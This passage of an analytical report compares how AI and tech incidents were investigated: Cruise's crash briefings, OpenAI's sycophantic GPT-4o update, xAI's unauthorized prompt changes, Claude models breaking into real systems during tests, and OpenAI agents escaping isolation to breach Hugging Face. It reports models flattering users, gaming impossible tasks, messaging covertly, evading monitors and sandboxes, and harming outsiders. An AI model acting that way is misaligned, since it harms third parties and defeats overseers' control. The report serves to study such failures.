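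The board was part of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose director appointed its members. Some were federal officials, and others were private-sector experts who kept their regular jobs. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) says that the board could not regulate companies or compel evidence. The department excluded four members from the Microsoft review because of possible conflicts of interest. Twelve others worked on it, including eight officials.

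Microsoft therefore did not control the board's members, scope or final text, but it could have refused to cooperate. Some organizations had declined requests during the board's first review, of a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, though more than 80 companies responded (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022). The board called Log4j an "easy" case because the flaw affected thousands of organizations and few of them were under investigation. It expected more resistance when an incident centered on one organization, and asked Congress for limited subpoena power. The Record reported that Rob Silvers, the board's chair, told a conference that the board would rarely need this power. Congress did not grant it.

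The board said Microsoft cooperated fully anyway. The company probably had little choice, since the federal government was a major customer and a victim of the theft. Officials from the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the FBI sat on the board, and Microsoft would have had a hard time defending a refusal to tell them how hackers had read a cabinet secretary's email.

The government also had its own evidence. The State Department had its logs, the FBI and CISA had examined a copy of a server the hackers used, and CISA had reproduced part of the attack. A less powerful victim would have depended more on Microsoft's account. The board members' expertise probably helped too, because people who run security operations know what records a company should have. The board learned from interviewing Microsoft that the September post was wrong, then pressed for a correction.

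The House committee, which had subpoena power, had obtained Boeing's internal emails and minutes. The Microsoft report, which relied on cooperation, contains nothing comparable. A subpoena might have produced such records, though it probably would not have overcome Microsoft's claim of legal privilege.

### Conflicts of interest and the choice of cases

Biden had ordered the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but it never did. ProPublica reported that a full public account would have been devastating to Microsoft, which had long known about a flaw involved in the attack and refused to address it. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, suggested two other possible reasons in his written testimony to senators, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). A review might have embarrassed the government, or the board might have been unable to obtain the evidence without subpoenas.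 Herr called both explanations speculative.

The president, the homeland security secretary and CISA's director chose which incidents the board reviewed, and they did not have to explain why they passed over a case. Hackers had also abused Microsoft's identity systems in the SolarWinds attack, so an early review of that attack might have drawn attention to weaknesses in those systems before the 2023 theft. Herr recommended that the board publish its criteria for choosing cases and explain each choice.

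Critics also objected to the members' other jobs. In March 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, wrote to the department that companies might seek favor with CISA's director to win a seat, and then investigate their competitors. According to MeriTalk, he thought this could discourage companies from cooperating, and he opposed giving the board subpoena power while such concerns remained. The Washington Times (2024) noted that conflicts would be hard to eliminate because security experts often move between government and industry. Herr proposed making half the members full-time, which would keep some current expertise while ensuring enough independent votes to take on a controversial case.

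The exclusions reduced the risk of conflicts of interest in the Microsoft review. The four remaining private-sector members came from a bank, a telecommunications company, a think tank and a nonprofit security organization. The government officials had a different conflict, because the government was judging a theft from its own agencies. CISA helps protect those agencies, and one of its officials sat on the review. The board was much gentler with the government than with Microsoft. Its main finding about the government was that federal security requirements did not consistently demand sound handling of keys. The NTSB had a similar problem when it was part of the Transportation Department, and Herr thought the Cyber Safety Review Board should eventually become independent too.

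### The dismissals and the empty board

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, acting homeland security secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. In his memo, Huffman cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). Reports differed on who had lost their seats. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) described the removal of the non-government members, while The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported that all members had been removed and could reapply.

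No statute protected the board, so a memo was enough to dismiss all its members. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. Four Democratic senators later wrote that the dismissals had effectively ended that review. The department's incoming deputy secretary indicated that it would eventually bring the board back. But *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the department still had not announced any new members in November 2026.

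That month Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, and Microsoft again investigated itself. It blamed a defect introduced in July, a surge in traffic, and the loss of nearly 14 percent of its capacity for an unrelated reason. Its tests had missed the defect partly because they focused on weaker hardware. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) wrote that "self-serving explanations" like this one might be accurate but deserved skepticism, and wished for an independent board to check them. Hanson noted that the old board might not have taken the case, because it had never reviewed an accidental outage. No federal board is currently investigating why Microsoft's tests focused on weaker hardware, though two members of Congress introduced a bill in November to create a new board for cyber and AI incidents.

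## Company reports that admitted bad decisions: Cruise in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025

Readers can sometimes learn about organizational causes from a company's own report, without waiting for an outside inquiry. Microsoft left such causes out of its reports, but two reports on AI failures included them. In January 2024 the driverless-car company Cruise published a review in which lawyers it had hired blamed its leaders. In May 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that it had been wrong to release an update that some of its testers had doubts about.

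### The Cruise crash and the next day's briefings

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The collision threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at about 19 mph, stopped for a fraction of a second, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with California's utilities commission alongside the lawyers' review. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after this kind of side collision it pulled over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from registering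 this, so the car moved off again. It stopped for good only when one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent thought that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman either. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company's staff had not disclosed the dragging when they spoke to officials the day after it happened. A day after the suspension, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its employees had known and what they had told regulators. The table is based on the accounts of the firm and federal prosecutors.

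| Time on October 3, 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m. | Press staff, unaware of the dragging, draft a statement that the car stopped immediately after the impact |
| 2:14 a.m. | The car's full video becomes available, but no employee receives a notice |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues in a company chat channel that the car moved with the woman under it |
| 6:00 to 6:45 a.m. | Senior staff discuss the dragging in two meetings, and a link to the full video goes out |
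| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the federal regulator NHTSA and does not mention the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the DMV and does not mention the dragging |
| Afternoon | Cruise sends NHTSA a written crash report that omits the dragging, and separately sends the full video |

### The lawyers' findings

Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unlimited access to its staff and records. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the first meeting with officials. Notes from a rehearsal for the NHTSA briefing called the dragging "the biggest issue".

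The employees giving the briefings planned to play the full video and wait for questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. They didn't ask about it, and nobody from Cruise brought it up. That afternoon, San Francisco's transit, police and fire officials saw the video clearly and asked about the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel traced this silence partly to the company's preoccupation with the press. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. "We are under siege," a vice president wrote that night. Leaders concentrated on correcting those stories, and staff kept giving journalists the inaccurate statement and an incomplete video well into the afternoon.

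The lawyers also described how the company was run. More than 200 people passed through the online "war room", but there was "no captain of the ship". The chief legal officer and the vice president for global government affairs went into briefings without knowing about the dragging. The chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash. A paralegal was mainly responsible for the crash reports that federal rules required, and Cruise's lawyers did little to supervise the work.

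Quinn Emanuel's list of reasons for the failure begins with "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and continues with an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The firm said several of these weaknesses predated the accident. These are organizational causes, and the firm documented them better than the NTSB documented Uber's safety culture, because it could quote dated messages between named executives. It also recommended organizational remedies, including a regulatory team that reports directly to the chief executive and a requirement that both a lawyer and a senior safety officer or engineer approve every crash report.

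Few people may have learned this from the news. The programmer Dan Luu compared the review with five news stories about it and suspected that four were written by people who had not read the review.

### What the two reviews left out

Quinn Emanuel explained why Cruise handled its regulators badly, but not why a Cruise car drove off with a woman underneath it. The law firm's mandate excluded the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes, which the lawyers reasonably left to people with engineering expertise. Exponent had that expertise, but its assignment excluded Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology".

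Neither review therefore covered the organizational history of the dragging. Someone at Cruise had approved a rule that let a car move after hitting a person if the software classified the impact as a side collision. A board like the one that investigated Columbia would have asked who approved the rule, whether anyone had tested the car with a person underneath, and why the map error wasn't caught. It would also have asked about schedule pressure, since Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco and had plans for several other cities. Cruise could publish a harsh account of its leaders that did not address whether it had put the cars on the road too soon.

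Who hired the lawyers may also have affected their report. Quinn Emanuel worked jointly for Cruise and for holding companies of General Motors (GM), which owned about 79 percent of Cruise. The lawyers wrote in a footnote that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". That may be true, but the conclusion is convenient for GM, and the footnote gives little support for it.

Most of the leaders Quinn Emanuel criticized had also left Cruise by the time the review came out. Cruise announced that nine people had left in December, after the departures of its chief executive, chief product officer and head of communications. A company can blame former managers more easily than current ones. But Quinn Emanuel had advised the boards during its investigation to reconsider the leadership, so the departures were partly a result of the review.

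The layoffs also hindered the investigation. Cruise cut 24 percent of its staff in mid-December, while the lawyers were still investigating. Some contractors who had been at the scene refused interviews after losing their jobs. The lawyers also learned too late of two remote operators who, according to a colleague's notes, had seen the car move after the impact. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The lawyers interviewed no regulators, so they had only Cruise's account of the meetings.

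### Publishing under pressure

Cruise published the review on January 25, 2024, but by then the company had little chance of keeping it private. In December the utilities commission had ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalized for misleading the agency. According to Fortune (2024), the possible fine was $1.5 million, and Cruise had offered $75,000. On January 12 a judge at the commission told Cruise to attach the review to its settlement proposal by the end of the month. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

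Cruise's candor also helped it legally. In November 2024, prosecutors agreed to defer a criminal charge against the company in return for a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance program and three years of good behavior. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, one reason was that Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly and published the findings. NHTSA had separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September for incomplete crash reports.

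In its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise also admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. The admission cast doubt on the review's weakest finding. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence so far "does not establish" that employees meant to mislead regulators. The firm attributed the omission from the written reports to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and left the reporting to a paralegal.

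The two accounts are partly compatible. The lawyers' argument about intent was mostly about the meetings, where employees did try to play the video, while the criminal charge was about the written report. A company may also admit to a charge because a trial would cost more. Even so, the lawyers described a misunderstanding where the company later admitted a crime, and their clients had the most to lose on the question of intent.

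### How OpenAI decided to release the GPT-4o update

OpenAI was under much less legal pressure when it explained a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users when it should have been honest with them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

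OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. In it, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" when adjusting the model's personality, and promised better training and more testing. It did not discuss the decision to release the update. A few days later, on May 2, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, in which a company scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring kind. The scores combine several signals, such as whether a response is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial,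 had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then described how the update had passed its reviews. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial comparing the new model with the old one seemed to like the update. The company also had experienced staff talk to each model before release, in sessions it called "vibe checks". Some of these testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy.

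No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. Its published guidelines for the model discouraged the behavior, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The company had to weigh favorable numbers against a few people's unease, and it went with the numbers. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," OpenAI wrote. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

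OpenAI's account goes further than CrowdStrike's explanation of a missing test because it also describes which evidence could stop a release. Safety tests could block one, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception were used mainly to track progress. Testers could raise concerns about the model's personality but had no formal authority to delay a release. OpenAI called its review of model behavior "less robust and formalized" than its review of recognized safety risks. This counts as an organizational cause because it concerns who had the authority to stop a release.

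Thiokol's engineers faced a similar difficulty the night before the Challenger launch, when they had a well-founded worry but incomplete data to support it. OpenAI's main remedy for this problem was a promise to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the numbers looked good. OpenAI also promised to add a sycophancy test, which would catch this failure if it happened again, but giving weight to testers' judgment might also catch failures that nobody has thought to measure.

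### What OpenAI did not explain

The May 2 post does not identify who made the decision. OpenAI wrote "we decided", which could mean a product manager, a committee or the chief executive. The post also omits how many testers had concerns, whether any recommended a delay, and whether the people who approved the release heard the concerns firsthand. The NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch in 1986 had not heard the engineers' concerns firsthand.

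The post also does not mention a deadline. OpenAI might have had one, or the team might have thought the update was minor, as its remark that it had expected a "fairly subtle" change suggests. The difference matters because a promise to listen to testers will be harder to keep if a launch date or a competitor's release puts the company under pressure to launch. The post does not explain why the company added users' approval to the training signals at that point, or whether anyone had a target for how much people used ChatGPT.

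The failure was also fairly easy to admit. OpenAI had already reversed the update, many users had seen the flattery for themselves, and the company could present its mistake as trusting its customers too much. The admission could still be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of what a company will write when outsiders have suffered a loss, as they did in the breach covered by OpenAI's 2026 technical report.

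### Reports about bugs and individuals

Other AI companies' postmortems have focused more on the technical fault. In September 2025, after weeks of complaints that its Claude models were giving worse answers, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which described three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 16 percent of requests to one model in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip.

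In December 2024, engineers added a temporary fix for a different problem and accidentally hid the compiler error. They removed that fix in August because they thought they had solved the underlying fault, and the compiler error began to affect answers.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on unreliable tests, and that it had not connected a surge of complaints on August 29 with a routine change made that day. The tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic did not say whether anyone had asked for better tests. Its technical explanation may be adequate, since bugs sometimes come from ordinary mistakes, and an investigator who insists on blaming a manager for every bug will blame some who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load was harder to assess, because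 customers who suspected a deliberate decision to save computing power had no way to check the denial.

In April 2026 Anthropic did report a deliberate decision. Its coding tool, Claude Code, had seemed less capable for about a month, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced this to three changes. One was a bug, and another was an instruction to write shorter answers, which lowered scores on a test by 3 percent. The third was a choice to make Claude think less by default, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff." Like OpenAI, it was admitting to a product decision it had already reversed, in this case after five weeks.

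xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pointed to individuals. In February 2025 users found that xAI had told its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking. In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and said that someone had gotten around its review process.

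In James Reason's terms, both explanations stop at an active failure. If one employee could rewrite a widely used chatbot's instructions in February, and someone could do it again three months later, the weakness was in xAI's controls. The company partly acknowledged this in May by promising to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. But it didn't say why it hadn't taken these steps after the first episode.

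In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. This time xAI apologized and blamed a code update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update had restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. xAI published that wording but did not explain who had written it or why nobody had tested the result.

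### Anthropic's reports on unintended actions in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported more serious failures, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. In that first account, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor the outside partner that built the tests had known about the error. It added that both could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, for example by checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran. These were missing checks, like the missing test at CrowdStrike.

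Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described changes to monitoring and test environments. On September 9, the company published a long analysis of the models' behavior and withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now thought that Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and wrote that the company should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs.

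In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Near the end of the September report, Anthropic examined its decision about which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. The first version's training included exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks on which it was rewarded only for giving up. The second version, which Anthropic released, was trained without these exercises. It behaved slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic concluded that customers would probably prefer it too.

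Anthropic later called removing the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information", and thought it had probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior. In a follow-up experiment that supports this, researchers gave more of the exercises to a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training. Its median score on a ten-point scale of self-serving reasoning, where lower is better, was 2, compared with 4 for the released model. This doesn't show that the exercises would have prevented the attack, and Anthropic said it could not find a single root cause for the behavior.

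This is the most significant admission in any of the self-authored reports discussed here, because the decision concerned safety training and the model went on to harm outsiders. The decision also resembles OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o. Both companies released a new version when they had clear evidence that people liked it and only faint evidence of a problem. Anthropic promised not to accept "this sort of compromise" with more powerful models. In its account of the decision, the company does not say who made it, whether anyone objected, or whether a release date left too little time to check whether the small difference was real.

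A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covered less severe cases. It sorted them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

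Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that in one case a Claude model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

All four categories describe what Claude did. An organizational analysis would sort the same cases by what the company did, such as which team gave a model under test access to live websites and who was responsible for watching it. Anthropic restricted some of that access afterward, which suggests it saw the access as part of the problem. It withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but withholding the names makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's judgment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

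### The case for self-authored reports

Companies can report quickly. OpenAI published its fuller account a week after it finished releasing the GPT-4o update. On September 12, 2025, Anthropic wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it would publish a postmortem on its three bugs, and it did so five days later. The NTSB took 20 months to adopt its report on the Tempe crash. A customer deciding whether to trust a model's output this week can't wait that long, and neither can another company that might be making the same mistake.

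Publishing quickly can leave an account incomplete, as happened with Anthropic's in July. The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts but missed some, and it discovered a fourth break-in only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic still published its correction in six weeks, while Microsoft took six months. Outside scrutiny probably helped, because Anthropic's staff found the missed transcripts while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents.

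The companies also know things that outsiders would struggle to find out. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation by restarting the model from points in the middle of the attack and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An outside investigator would need the model, the complete record of the attack and substantial computing power to repeat this test. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB similarly had to rely on Uber for the record of how the company's software had classified Elaine Herzberg.

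Detailed reports are also useful to other engineers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticized OpenAI's first post as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. He also welcomed the technical detail in Anthropic's report on its three bugs.

Finally, companies sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts that nobody outside could have asked about. Anthropic disclosed that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. In its first post about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It could have stopped there, but it later disclosed that some of its testers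 had noticed something wrong before the release.

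## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of 2026: the company's report and the outside review

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Agents are AI models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own. This failure was harder for OpenAI to explain than the GPT-4o update.

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an outside review. Both accounts describe at length what the agents did, but neither explains why people at OpenAI let testing continue after three warnings.

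### Eight weeks from first sign to disclosure

The table lists what OpenAI's staff noticed and decided. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
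| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test does not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find an administrator-level compromise of an internal service and take the service offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume, with several fixes in place |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI notices |
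| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | Another monitoring alert leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

On June 27, on-call staff traced the alert to agents that were exchanging messages during a test. Another team at the company had noticed similar messages in late May. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident on July 5 and 6 were not aware of these exchanges or their significance.

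When OpenAI explains this gap in its companion post, it mentions only the late-May observation. The June 27 alert makes the gap look worse because it came from the company's own security monitoring only eight days earlier, and one would expect the people in charge of incident response to have heard about it. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy may apply here, as it did to NASA's briefings on O-ring damage.

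The July 5 response was a competent repair. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they knew about, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to the service's maker. Then they restarted the tests, and by July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet. Staff had fixed the faulty service without asking what the agents' behavior meant, much as NASA had treated foam damage as a repair job between flights.

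All of this looks easier in hindsight than it was. The June 27 alert concerned a test of hacking ability, so suspicious network activity may have looked like the test working as intended. That excuse is weaker for July 5, when responders had found a compromise that no test was supposed to produce. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

### A report about technical lessons

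OpenAI's first disclosure, on July 21, left many people dissatisfied. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report, with oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee.

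OpenAI's report is long and often frank about the technology. The company admitted that its isolation controls had failed and that it had missed the intrusion while it was happening. It attributed the agents' conduct to habits that training had reinforced, such as cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible and communicating without permission. It called the breach "an outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. That is hard to reconcile with the report's own account of May, when agents with tasks they could not complete had already exchanged messages and reached the internet.

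The table at the end of the report has nearly 70 entries, almost all about what the agents did. OpenAI included the rebuilding of its internal service and the July 19 alert, but left out the late-May observation, the June 27 decision and the July 7 resumption of tests. These omissions are consistent with the table's heading, "Key Technical Events", but a reader who relies on the table will learn the minute at which agents took over particular systems without learning when people could have stopped them.

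OpenAI wrote that its report "focuses on the technical lessons" and that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, including the "process and operating practices" that shaped its handling of the early signs. That second review could produce organizational findings, and any explanation of June 27 and July 7 would presumably come from it. OpenAI wrote that the work would lead to further improvements, but gave no completion date and did not promise to publish it. It is unclear whether the company has released any findings since.

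For now, the best evidence about the organization is in the list of remedies. OpenAI planned to:

- define which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, and how urgently
- specify which teams must take part in the response
- clarify "decision rights", meaning who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify an affected company or approve a restart

OpenAI clarified who may stop a test, which implies that people had not been sure who could, but the company did not say so outright. Similarly, after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing announced a new safety organization without saying which failures had made it necessary.

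One of the new rules is more than a clarification, because it changes what happens by default. On June 27, the test apparently went on unless someone saw a reason to stop it. Now, when an automated monitor raises a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. By contrast, the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were in effect asked to prove that it was unsafe to fly. An organizational inquiry might have recommended a rule like OpenAI's. The company did not discuss why the default had been different before.

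The report treats several other choices as background. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards during the tests, and it explained that it did so to measure the models' full abilities. The company already had a system for reading agents' written reasoning, but had mostly applied it to employees' use of coding agents, not to research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The report does not explain who had decided where to use the monitoring, or whether cost was a reason.

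The choice of test is another example. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. OpenAI treated this as a finding about how agents behave under difficult conditions, but it is also about the company's decision to give its most persistent model tasks that might have no solution, along with far more computing time than its customers get.

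CrowdStrike, the security company behind the faulty update of 2024, checked the main findings of OpenAI's report. OpenAI describes it as one of the outside experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement because it can help them keep an expert's findings confidential under legal privilege. Microsoft had invoked the same kind of privilege when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked why the company had not corrected its post.

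Even the technical account had gaps. Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face's postmortem, published four weeks earlier, contained more technical evidence, including lines of code. Withholding some technical details may be sensible, since they can help future attackers, but naming the committee that approved a restart would not.

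### What a Columbia-style board would have asked

The Columbia board found out about Node 2 by reading NASA's slides and emails and by talking to employees. A board with the same access to OpenAI would probably have asked questions like these:

- On deadlines: Why did tests resume on July 7, two days after responders found the compromise? Was a model's release waiting for the results? What would another week have cost, and did anyone work that out?
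- On staffing: Who was on call on June 27, a Saturday, and on July 5, the Sunday of a holiday weekend? How many other alerts were they handling? Did anyone who studies misbehavior in AI models look at the evidence?
- On authority: Could the on-call staff stop a test themselves, or only advise someone else? Who approved the restart, and what had that person read? When did the chief executive and the board's safety committee first hear about any of this?
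- On dissent: Whom did the team tell in late May, and did it recommend stopping? Did anyone object on June 27 or July 7? What would have happened to an engineer who refused to restart the tests?

The public evidence is relevant to some of these questions but doesn't settle them. A product launch was approaching when the tests resumed. OpenAI's August report called Astra its next model, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026). That is a reason to ask about schedule pressure, but the Columbia board had much more evidence, including a countdown clock and a slide about days of margin. OpenAI also said that the model behind most of the breach was a research prototype it never meant to release.

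There is slightly more evidence that people had become used to the warning signs. Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter cites a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Several OpenAI researchers also told the outside reviewers that, since at least May, these models had tended to set up unauthorized ways of communicating. If staff knew this at the time and had come to see it as a nuisance, the case would closely fit Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

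But the Time quotation comes from one unnamed employee, and the researchers may have discovered the pattern only while investigating the breach. Dated emails and chat messages would show when they discovered it. Quinn Emanuel used such records to establish what Cruise's employees knew and when.

### The terms of the outside review

METR and Redwood called their work an independent investigation, but it better fits the definition of a commissioned review because OpenAI chose the reviewers and set their scope and access. The reviewers were open about this, and most of the terms in the table appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

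| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, under contract to METR |
| Time on site | Six days, in three visits between July 29 and August 16 |
| Questions | Seven, about the agents and the test |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI |
| Out of scope | The safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies |
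| Main model | Unavailable |
| Control of the text | OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information, apart from the broad scope and terms of the review |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models |

OpenAI explained the dates by saying that agents first gained administrator access to the internal service on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The dates excluded the activity in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. In practice the period was even shorter, because nearly all the data the reviewers saw dated from July 7 or later.

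The agreed questions limited the review more than the agreed dates did. The alert of June 27, the discovery of July 5 and the restart of July 7 all fell within the agreed period, but the reviewers could not assess them because they had agreed to leave out how well OpenAI investigated and responded. Six of the seven questions covered matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed.

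The reviewers answered that it had. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets were impossible to attack in the intended way, and an impossible task pushes agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it covers only the test. The list did not include the natural next question of why OpenAI ran the test in that form.

OpenAI put off examining its own conduct until a later review, and the outside reviewers had agreed not to examine it. As a result, neither of the two long reports, published on the same day, covered who let the tests continue. The two reviews at Cruise left a similar gap.

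METR had published a description of a good investigation of this kind on July 28, one day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. Three subjects on that list are missing from the review:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behavior

OpenAI addressed the last of these in its own report. The reviewers did not check the data OpenAI used, and they did not see the report before it came out.

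### Access, tools and judgment calls

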